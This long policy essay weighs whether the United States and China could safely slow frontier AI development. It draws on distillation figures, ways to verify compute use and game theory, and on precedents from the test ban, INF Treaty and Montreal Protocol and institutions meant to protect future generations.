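Suppose an American company releases a model as soon as it is finished, and a Chinese company matches it seven months later. If the American company holds the model for six months first, a Chinese company that needs to learn from the released model will match it about 13 months after it was finished. By roughly that time, the Chinese company could also have matched it without learning from it. Customers would still see a Chinese equivalent seven months after the American release, but the gap between the two countries' laboratories would have almost doubled.

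The example assumes that Chinese companies learn nothing until the release. But thieves could copy the model before then, and researchers could talk about how they built it. A delay also does little about the danger that worries Amodei most. A company could use the withheld model to build a stronger one, so after six months its most capable system might be one that no outsider had tested.

### Objections and other estimates

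The case for a safe slowdown depends on how much Chinese companies copy American models, which nobody can measure well. *America First*, by mtslive, describes the evidence that Chinese progress depends on American models as mostly a few interesting tweets. It adds that American companies have adopted important techniques from Chinese ones. If Chinese companies copy less than ChinaTalk supposes, American delays would slow them less.

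Anthropic is more confident that copying matters, and says China is close because of distillation and gaps in export controls. It has a commercial interest in both subjects, but it has published figures on distillation. In February it reported that Chinese companies it accused of distillation had 16 million exchanges with its models. About 13 million came from MiniMax, which concentrated on getting the models to write software.

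Copying may already be getting harder. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99%. The company expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Coding ability is especially hard to protect, because customers need to see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. Better protection would increase the American lead, which would make limits on computing power less risky. It would also mean that delaying releases prevents less copying.

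Estimates of the US lead over China in AI vary widely. In 2025, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* put China three to six months behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap was once 12 to 14 months and has narrowed to two or three, and expresses doubt that denying China computing power can preserve the lead. Trump said in September that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people thought it was two years.

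Halving American computing power could erase the country's lead over China if the Asia Society's figure is right. But if Trump's larger figure is right, the United States has more room to slow down than ChinaTalk estimated, so his belief is a poor reason to think that any restraint would end the lead.

The value of winning the race also matters. The Asia Society's analysis argues that AI has no finish line, since rivals can copy each advance, and compares a lead in AI to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is most likely to dominate in applications of AI, because it is already ahead in most advanced manufacturing. Safety rules for a few frontier developers would have little effect on competition in applications.

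The strongest reason to fear a small loss of ground is that AI now speeds up AI research. If each model helps produce the next one sooner, a company with a seven-month lead may pull further ahead every month. ChinaTalk's calculations use past trends, which would then be a poor guide. But faster self-improvement also supports the case for restraint, because it leaves less time to notice that a model has become dangerous.

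### How to check a slowdown

The United States could slow frontier AI development without a treaty if its lead were large enough. An agreement with China would allow a longer slowdown, but each country would want to check that the other was complying. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were, and what they were being used for.

Chips are easier to count than germs because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and those companies keep sales records. Smuggling makes the count less reliable. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with helping to send banned Nvidia chips to China, and he denies the charge. A Chinese company that obtained chips this way would not want to declare them, so the export controls that protect the American lead also make an accurate count harder.

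Large data centres are hard to hide. A country might agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so a training run of that size would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site of that size.

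A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as a missile silo looks the same however many warheads its missile carries. A developer could also divide the work among several smaller sites. Inspectors would need records from inside the data centre, such as logs of how long groups of chips worked together, and a way to confirm that nobody had altered them. Better training methods also let companies build equally capable models with less computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power.

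Outsiders cannot tell how long a company has delayed releasing a model, because they know the release date but not when training finished.

Evaluators inside companies could answer many of these questions, and they are the part of a verification system that has made the most progress. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators. But they work under voluntary arrangements with American companies and report nothing to Beijing, so China would have little reason to trust them. The United States would also need equivalent access to Chinese companies.

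No such access exists between the two countries. Trump's remark about not opening up to a rival and China's refusal to expose model weights suggest that it would be hard to arrange because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also learn enough to help their own side catch up. Counting chips and measuring electricity would expose fewer secrets than examining a model, so they would be the natural first steps. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for help developing such tools because nobody yet has a complete set.

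### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

The companies face something close to a prisoner's dilemma. A company may lose customers and researchers to competitors if it slows down alone, and may gain them if it keeps going while the others slow down. A law that applies to every frontier company can solve this problem within one country, which helps explain why executives have asked for such a law.

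If the danger is as serious as Amodei and the *Qiushi* essay suggest, a stag hunt seems the better description of the situation between the two governments. Loss of control over AI would harm the winner too, and a lead of about seven months is unlikely to bring lasting dominance if a rival can partly close it by copying. Each country would then worry mainly about slowing down alone.

ChinaTalk's analysis makes that worry smaller for the United States. In the stag hunt described at the start, a state that held back while its rival raced got 0, and it needed to be at least one-third sure of the rival's restraint. If it keeps part of its lead, that outcome might be worth 0.5. Holding back then pays on average when

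5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 0.2.

If the United States' payoff from slowing down alone were higher than 1, its payoff when both countries race, it should slow down whatever China did. China is behind and has no lead to protect it, so it might need more assurance before slowing down.

Someone who expects self-improving AI to turn a short lead into permanent control will still see a prisoner's dilemma. No one has the evidence to rule out that outcome, but it is a weaker basis for policy than it sounds, because the same person must also believe that the winner could control a system improving itself that quickly.

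Trump's statements fit neither game. He thinks the danger is a hoax and that the United States is far ahead, so he appears to prefer a race to a mutual slowdown, even one that China was certain to honour. Chip counts and inspections would not change his mind, because fear that China would cheat is not his main reason for refusing. He would first have to believe that the danger was real.

Disagreement about the danger is therefore the first obstacle to a slowdown in the United States, and rivalry makes it harder to overcome. Financial interests also matter. Stocks slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, and one of Trump's allies in the dispute was Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips.

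Elections are a less convincing explanation. Trump rejected the slowdown weeks before midterms in which AI and data centres were a liability for his party, and he kept that position after the party lost. Elections may matter more to whether an agreement could last. If the Chinese government agreed to limits with Trump, it would have to consider that he leaves office in January 2029 and that his successor could drop them as easily as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rule.

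## Three agreements that rivals did reach

The United States and China have not agreed to slow down AI, but rivals have sometimes accepted limits on dangerous technologies. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. That same year, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Public alarm helped bring about all three agreements.

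### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive dust, or fallout, over a wide area. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The most notorious, a 1954 American test in the Pacific code-named Bravo, exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 8 its designers had expected. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one crew member. A US government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

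Protests against nuclear testing spread around the world, and President Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing and began negotiating a complete ban. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin.

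The negotiators could not agree on inspections. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for 20 visits a year, and by April 1963 they and the British had come down to seven, according to a declassified history by ACDA, the former US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Khrushchev suspected the inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". The same trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing secrets later helped to defeat inspections for biological weapons.

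A mistake about earthquakes made the disagreement worse. The American figure of 20 visits came from the idea of checking a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. Suppose that ten of those 100 were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Seven visits would have had a 53% chance of finding at least one test, and three visits a 27% chance. But US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. If there were really only 50 unidentified tremors, ten of them tests, the three visits the Soviets offered would have had a 50% chance, almost as good as the American offer of seven had seemed.

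The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments keener on a treaty, but they still disagreed on the number of inspections. The United States had several times suggested leaving out underground tests, and Khrushchev had refused each time until he changed his mind in the late spring of 1963. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised as the best by any president since Roosevelt, and by late July the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed on a text. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating without entering the other's territory.

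Rivalry with China also helped. Kennedy hoped a treaty would put pressure on China, which was close to building its first bomb. The American negotiator thought Khrushchev, who was quarrelling with China, wanted to isolate it. China tested a bomb anyway in October 1964.

The US military chiefs could probably have stopped the treaty in the Senate. They supported it after the White House accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring, much as later presidents won support for arms control by agreeing to new weapons. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

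### What the underground exemption cost

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years. It did little to slow the arms race, because the United States and the Soviet Union could develop almost any new warhead underground, and such tests became routine. In 1971 the United States exploded a device of almost five megatons beneath an Alaskan island. Its purpose, according to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*, was to test a warhead for a missile defence system.

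Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that some American and Soviet underground tests also leaked radioactive gas and particles across international borders. The two governments had an informal understanding that spared them both public criticism over possible breaches of the treaty.

Exempting underground tests probably also weakened the demand for a complete ban. People had protested mainly about fallout, and the treaty removed most of it while leaving the weapons programmes in place. Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Still, the choice in 1963 was probably between a partial ban and none, because neither side would compromise on inspections.

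### The INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could hit Western Europe and East Asia but not the American mainland. In December 1979 NATO warned that it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles unless negotiations succeeded (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021). In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the NATO deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its missiles, a proposal that became known as the zero option. Moscow refused. The first American missiles arrived in late 1983, and the talks broke off until 1985.

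The planned deployments provoked huge protests in Western Europe. In the United States, the researcher Randall Forsberg had proposed a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly a million people marched for it in New York in June 1982, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. That autumn, ten states and dozens of cities and counties, covering about a third of the electorate, voted on the freeze. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the cities and counties. In five 1983 polls, an average of 72% of Americans supported it.

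Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the freeze campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", the words that Trump, Putin and Xi repeated in Shenzhen in 2026. Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser, later told Wittner that officials had seen the freeze as a possible threat to Reagan's re-election in 1984. The Democrats put the freeze in their platform that year, but Reagan won, and the movement faded.

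Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. According to Brookings (2016), he questioned why a country with a failing economy was spending so much on its military. In October 1986 he and Reagan met in Reykjavik and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but they disagreed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. Gorbachev was still insisting on a single package that covered the shield, long-range weapons and intermediate-range missiles.

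Gorbachev gave up the package in February 1987. The day before the Politburo approved the change, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum arguing for it, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published. Yakovlev based his case mainly on American politics. A scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office. Reagan therefore needed a success, but only a major Soviet initiative could produce a treaty in time. The American electoral calendar makes partners doubt that an agreement will last, but in this case it also gave the Soviet Union a reason to reach one quickly.

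Gorbachev then made several more concessions. He agreed to scrap 239 new Oka missiles, although by the Soviet account their range was only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. He also surprised the Americans by accepting their proposal for inspections at "any time and place", and he offered to go further than they were ready to go. A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier, because finding a single banned missile would prove a violation. Under a limit of 100 missiles, they would have had to find and count more than 100 to prove one.

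Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, together about 3 to 4% of the world's nuclear arsenals. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles, but it also had more to gain, because a Pershing II could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, while the Soviet missiles could not reach most of the United States. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had "removed a pistol held to our head". The treaty lasted until the United States left in 2019.

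### Protest, firmness or Soviet reform

George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992 that his party had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd", relied on strength, and been proved right. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, contrasts this claim with the recollections of Gorbachev and his advisers, who denied that American military power had intimidated them. The argument for firmness is very solid on one point, that NATO could not have traded away missiles it had never deployed. A freeze in 1982 would have blocked the Pershing II deployment and left the SS-20s in place. Reason's *The Left* argues on similar grounds that the peace movement's advice would have led to a worse treaty or none. But firmness alone had produced no agreement by 1985, more than a year after the missiles arrived.

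Wittner gives much of the credit to protest. Besides McFarlane's recollection, he cites a remark that Reagan made to his secretary of state in the autumn of 1983. If arms control remained an issue, Reagan said, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, and he often met their leaders. But the protesters lost their main battles. NATO deployed the missiles, Reagan was re-elected, and the American movement was shrinking well before 1987. In The Nation, an activist recalls speaking soon after the breakthrough to German Greens who seemed unsure what to make of it. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, finds the literature unbalanced on both sides. Historians of Reagan play down how much the freeze threatened him in 1982 and 1983, while former members wrote much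 of the movement's history.

Reagan had proposed the zero option before the freeze campaign reached its peak, and several historians now believe he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. Protest may have made him more willing to say so and to look for a partner.

Soviet reform fits the timing best. The zero option had been available since 1981 and the American missiles had been in place since 1983, but Moscow accepted the deal only after Gorbachev took power and dropped his own conditions. His generals could also defend the deal on military grounds, since Soviet conventional forces in Europe were larger than NATO's.

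Public opinion then made it hard for Western leaders to refuse. Margaret Thatcher disliked the treaty because she thought it weakened NATO's deterrent, but she endorsed it in May 1987, a month before a general election. She also wanted to stay close to Reagan, so the election was not her only motive. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had similar doubts, but neither the German public nor Washington supported him. In August he promised to give up 72 older missiles that Moscow wanted the treaty to cover.

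### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields people from ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer. American consumers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein suggests that people reacted so strongly because they could easily imagine skin cancer and because giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice.

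Industry resisted further controls. A senior executive at the American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". European governments were even more reluctant. Britain earned a good deal from exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, another large producer.

Two developments changed this. In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned by 40% since 1957, and the "ozone hole" alarmed the public. DuPont made progress with substitutes, and in 1986 it endorsed international limits. American companies were ahead of foreign ones in developing substitutes and stood to sell more of them if every country had to switch. Economic competition, which helped to delay Europe's AI rules, in this case gave the largest producer a reason to want regulation.

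Officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about how far to go until economic studies showed that the benefits would far exceed the costs. Sunstein reproduces these estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency, in billions of 1985 dollars, and gives the ozone losses expected in each case:

| | No controls | US acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
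| Costs to the US | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits came mostly from preventing skin cancer, which the agency expected to kill more than five million extra Americans by 2165 if nobody acted. Estimates this far ahead depend heavily on assumptions, including a low discount rate. But the estimated benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs, so they could have been far too high without changing the conclusion.

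The United States gained from restraint whatever others did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because American cuts alone would only have delayed the damage. By 2100 the ozone layer would have been almost as thin as with no controls.

Other countries had less to gain, or thought they did. The Europeans wanted to freeze CFC production and the Americans wanted to cut it by 95%, and in September 1987 they settled on a 50% cut by 1998. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a country could not profit by staying out and attracting other countries' producers. Developing countries got ten extra years before their cuts began. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused over 90% of the problem. Richer countries later set up a fund,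 initially of $400 million, to help poorer ones comply.

The Senate approved the protocol unanimously in 1988. Governments tightened it several times, and global emissions of the chemicals fell by more than 95%. Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on climate change, which the United States rejected. Influential studies had found that Kyoto would cost the country more than it gained, and the Senate opposed such an agreement by 95 votes to 0. Both problems were global, slow and scientifically uncertain, so these features cannot explain why the United States led on one and rejected the agreement on the other.

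### An experiment with an unknown danger point

Governments often try to avoid a catastrophe by agreeing on a limit, such as a maximum level of warming. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether it matters if governments know the point at which the danger begins. They divided 400 students at a German university into 40 groups of ten.

Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool contained fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Students first proposed a group total and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. They then decided how much to give.

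In some groups, a computerised spinning wheel determined the size of the loss, between €10 and €20, after everyone had contributed. In others it determined the threshold, between 100 and 200 chips, and in a fourth set of groups it determined both.

| What the wheel decided | Average total proposed | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
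| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss 18 times out of 20, and each of the two failures came from one person who gave much less than promised. Groups that did not know the threshold proposed more but gave about half as much. At least three-quarters of their members broke their pledges.

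The incentives explain the difference. When the threshold is 150 and the others have given 135, a student who gives the last 15 chips pays €6 and avoids losing €15. If anyone holds back even one chip, every member loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. Each member also receives the usual €0.05 per chip, so a student who pays €1 for an expensive chip gets back only €0.20, although the chip is worth €2 to the group. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns something like a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

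Better science could help, but only if it greatly narrowed the uncertainty about the threshold. With a range of *R* chips, an extra chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to the person who gives it, which exceeds its price of €1 only when *R* is below about 16. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore not have been enough. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes such a dividing line, with cooperation failing when uncertainty is above it and succeeding when it is below. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage.

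Governments, unlike students playing once for a few euros, can bargain for years and punish those who cheat. But the result suggests why leaders might sincerely agree that AI could become catastrophic and still do too little about it. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before people lose control of it. American laws and bills use 10²⁶ calculations as a convenient legal threshold, but no one has shown that danger begins there. Each company or country can therefore tell itself that one more step probably won't cause a catastrophe.

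Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives by other means, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. A country that loses more from being shut out of trade than it gains from ignoring the limits will want to join once it expects others to do so, even if nobody knows the danger point. Access to advanced chips might serve a similar purpose in an AI agreement, although a country that can make its own would have less to fear from losing access.

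### What made agreement possible

In all three cases the parties could check compliance by means they would accept. They could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere without visiting the test sites. Scientists could measure CFCs in the air, and a small number of companies made most of them. The INF inspections were far more intrusive, and the Soviet Union accepted them because Gorbachev feared them less than earlier Soviet leaders had. A country's willingness to accept inspections therefore depends partly on who governs it.

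People could also picture the harm. Fallout, skin cancer and missiles near European towns frightened voters, while multiple-warhead missiles and biological laboratories mostly did not. The drawback was that alarm pushed governments to deal with what people could see. The test ban, for example, ended most fallout without ending the development of new weapons.

Each agreement needed the consent of only a few parties. Three governments negotiated the test ban, and two negotiated the INF Treaty. More than 60 countries met in Montreal, but the United States, the European Community and a handful of companies largely decided the outcome. France and China damaged the test ban by staying out of it, but they could not veto it, whereas any member of the autonomous weapons talks can veto an agreement.

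Leaders got some reward while they were still in office, although the main benefits did not always come that soon. The INF missiles were gone within about three and a half years of the signing. Most of the people the Montreal Protocol will save belong to later generations, but Reagan could support it because it cost little and voters already liked it. A measure with distant benefits may therefore pass if it is inexpensive and already popular, which is more encouraging than if only quick benefits could win support.

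These conditions are not enough. A ban on multiple-warhead missiles met at least two of them in 1970, but the United States did not want to give up its lead. In the three successful cases, the parties had substitutes for what they gave up: underground tests, the roughly 97% of their nuclear weapons that they kept, and other chemicals that industry could sell. Armies that want drones that can get past jamming have only partial substitutes, such as optical fibre. A company asked to stop building more capable AI models could still sell its existing ones, but that may not be much of a substitute for investors who expect the next model to be worth far more.

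## Offices and laws meant to protect future generations

Some governments have tried to correct short-termism. Israel, Hungary and Wales each created an office to speak for people not yet born or too young to vote. Britain passed a law that sets limits on greenhouse gas emissions years in advance. Israel's office lasted five years, and Hungary's lost its independence after about four. The Welsh office and the British law are still in place, but Conservative politicians have promised to abolish both.

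### Israel's power of delay

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in March 2001, and a judge, Shlomo Shoham, became its commissioner. Under the law, translated in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), Shoham received every bill and could demand documents from public bodies and take part in committee debates. When he thought a bill mattered for future generations, the committee's chair had to give him "reasonable time" to prepare an opinion, and a summary of his opinion went to the full parliament with the bill.

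Shoham's right to prepare an opinion let him delay bills, and a delay late in a session can kill a bill. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) call this an effective veto in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*. Shoham rarely used it, and only behind the scenes, because he risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", as quoted in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017).

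His clearest influence was on pensions. Israel's pension funds had misjudged future trends and run into deficit, and he sat on the steering committee that drew up a compulsory pension law.

Members of the Knesset complained that the commission cost too much and interfered in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him, which was enough to end the commission.

### Hungary's ombudsman

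Hungary's parliament created its office for future generations in 2007 after years of lobbying by campaign groups, according to the journal Solutions. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, became the first commissioner the next year. The constitution guaranteed a right to a healthy environment, and his office investigated complaints about violations of that right. He could suspend administrative orders, take cases to court and demand an end to activities that damaged the environment.

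Jones and colleagues report that Fülöp's office handled more than 200 substantial cases a year and won many of them. But the research project Converge found that the office had only limited influence on legislation.

The Fidesz party won two-thirds of parliamentary seats in 2010, enough to replace the constitution without help from other parties. Its new constitution merged Hungary's four specialist commissioners into one office from January 2012. Fülöp became a deputy with a staff of four and could use his powers only with the chief ombudsman's approval. He resigned that year because of the merger, according to the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *The Role of the Ombudsman*. The post still exists at the lower rank.

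Jones and colleagues think Fülöp's interventions against businesses and the government probably created pressure to weaken his office. But the merger also abolished the separate commissioners for privacy and minority rights, so Fidesz may simply have wanted fewer independent watchdogs.

### The Welsh commissioner

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires Welsh public bodies, currently 55, to set long-term objectives and report on their progress. It also created a commissioner with a seven-year term. The commissioner can review a public body's work and make recommendations, which the body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow (Minnis, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, 2026). A body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons, but the commissioner cannot block or delay anything.

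The best-known case is a planned £1.4 billion motorway around the city of Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that the road conflicted with the Act. Clark (2018), in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*, reports that the Welsh Government called this "wholly unwarranted". In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road. He publicly confirmed that the Act had been instrumental, according to Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*.

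Howe may have had less influence than this suggests. Drakeford had become first minister only six months earlier, and he may have disliked an expensive road anyway. Clark (2019) reports in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that Howe arranged a meeting with the government soon after the decision because they still disagreed fundamentally about what the Act required.

The Welsh Conservatives (2026) promised in their manifesto to abolish the office of the Future Generations Commissioner, as one of several cuts to wasteful spending. The office's budget peaked at £1.8 million a year. Plaid Cymru formed the government after the May 2026 election, and the second commissioner, Derek Walker, has stayed in post. His office works mainly on health, food, nature and the economy, but it has recently taken up AI as well and called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales.

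### Do governments abolish the offices that can obstruct them?

Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians tend to reject offices that receive too much power too early. They discuss seven bodies:

| Body | Strongest power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Delaying bills | Ended in 2006 |
| Hungary's commissioner | Suspending administrative orders | Lost its independence in 2012 |
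| Welsh commissioner | Recommendations that public bodies must answer | In operation since 2016 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Advising parliament | In operation since 1993 |
| Scotland's Futures Forum | Research and public debate | In operation since 2005 |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Advising the government | In operation since 2009 |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | Reviewing government plans | Government removed it in 2010 |

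Three of the seven bodies failed, including both of those that could stop or delay a decision. If this power made no difference and the three had failed at random, both would be among them about one time in seven, so the sample is too small to rule out chance.

The British commission shows that even a weak office can be abolished. It often disagreed with government policy, and no law protected it. Finland's committee, by contrast, consists of 17 members of parliament from all parties, so its criticism comes from colleagues. It had broad support from the start, and that may explain its survival just as well as its lack of formal power does.

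### Why a promise to the future is hard to keep

A legislature that can create an office by an ordinary vote can usually abolish it the same way. In Britain, a later Parliament can repeal any law an earlier one passed. Protections for future generations therefore last only if a government would lose more than it gained by repealing them.

Suppose that abolishing an office would set a government back 2 points, 1 in parliamentary time and 1 in lost support. If the office's delays set ministers back 5 points, they will abolish it. If its critical reports set them back only 1, they will tolerate it. A powerful office can survive only if abolishing it would set the government back more than 5 points, because the procedure is difficult or because enough people would defend the office.

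A constitution makes such offices and laws harder to abolish, but Hungary's offered little protection once one party held two-thirds of the seats in parliament. An executive order offers even less because a new president can revoke it, as Trump did when he cancelled Biden's AI reporting rule.

It is hard to find defenders for these offices and laws because the people who would benefit most cannot vote, as González-Ricoy points out in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a survey in six countries, including the United States, India and Brazil, in which more than 75% supported institutions for future generations. But this support may not translate into votes, since Americans also tell pollsters that they want disaster prevention and rarely reward it at elections.

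González-Ricoy distinguishes between bodies that take decisions away from politicians and rules that bind politicians. Rules may win more public trust. In survey experiments by the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, binding rules raised support for long-term investments, but handing control to an independent body did not. People could not easily tell what the independent officials wanted, so they were unsure whether the promised benefits would arrive.

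### The UK Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set a legal cap on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period, about 12 years before the period begins. In 2021, for example, the government set the budget for 2033 to 2037, when different ministers will almost certainly be in office. Under the Act, the Climate Change Committee, a group of independent experts, recommends each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress, and ministers must respond.

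The Act cannot force a government to cut emissions in any particular way, but courts can enforce the duties it imposes. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful.

Britain met its first three carbon budgets, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level. The Act does not explain all of this fall, since emissions were already declining before 2008, and a recession, the switch from coal to gas and the Covid-19 pandemic reduced them further. There is better evidence that the committee changed how officials make policy. Averchenkova and colleagues cite research, some of it Averchenkova's own, that found expert committees in Britain, Ireland and New Zealand had been instrumental in bringing long-term thinking into climate policy. Twenty-four European countries now have such a body or have passed a law to create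 one.

The Act had support from both main parties for 17 years. The Conservatives backed it in opposition, and their prime minister Theresa May strengthened its target to net zero in 2019. On 2 October 2025 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the Act forces ministers to adopt policies that raise energy bills and drive industry out of Britain, while global emissions keep rising. The party would replace the Act with a strategy that puts cheap energy first.

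Critics of the Act also accuse the Climate Change Committee of dictating policy. Ward, of the London School of Economics, replies that the committee only gives advice and that elected ministers and Parliament make the decisions.

May called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded ‘catastrophic mistake’ by May*). Business groups also objected, warning that repeal would undermine investment and lead to job losses (Murray, *'A terrible decision for business'*). The Act has therefore gained living, organised defenders with money at stake, which Shoham and Fülöp largely lacked. These defenders may not be able to save it, because the Conservatives could repeal the Act by an ordinary vote if they won a majority at the next election, due by August 2029. The pledge may already be doing some harm, because a company deciding whether to build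 a wind farm must now consider that the targets could disappear.

A similar law would be harder to write for engineered pandemics or AI, because nobody can measure the annual risk of a catastrophe the way officials count tonnes of carbon dioxide and compare the total with a budget. The law would have to set targets for something countable, such as stocks of vaccine or the share of laboratories that pass a safety inspection, and a government could meet all of them without addressing the main danger.

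### Why central banks have lasted longer

Central banks have more power than any of these offices, and most have kept it. The Bank of England has set interest rates without ministers' approval since 1997, under governments of both main parties, although Parliament could end its independence with an ordinary law.

The argument for central bank independence also starts from short-termism. A government that cuts interest rates before an election can get faster growth at once and higher inflation later. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that this fails once workers and lenders learn to expect the inflation, because they demand higher wages and interest rates in advance. The country then gets the inflation without the extra growth. An independent central bank has no election to win, so its promise to keep inflation low is more believable.

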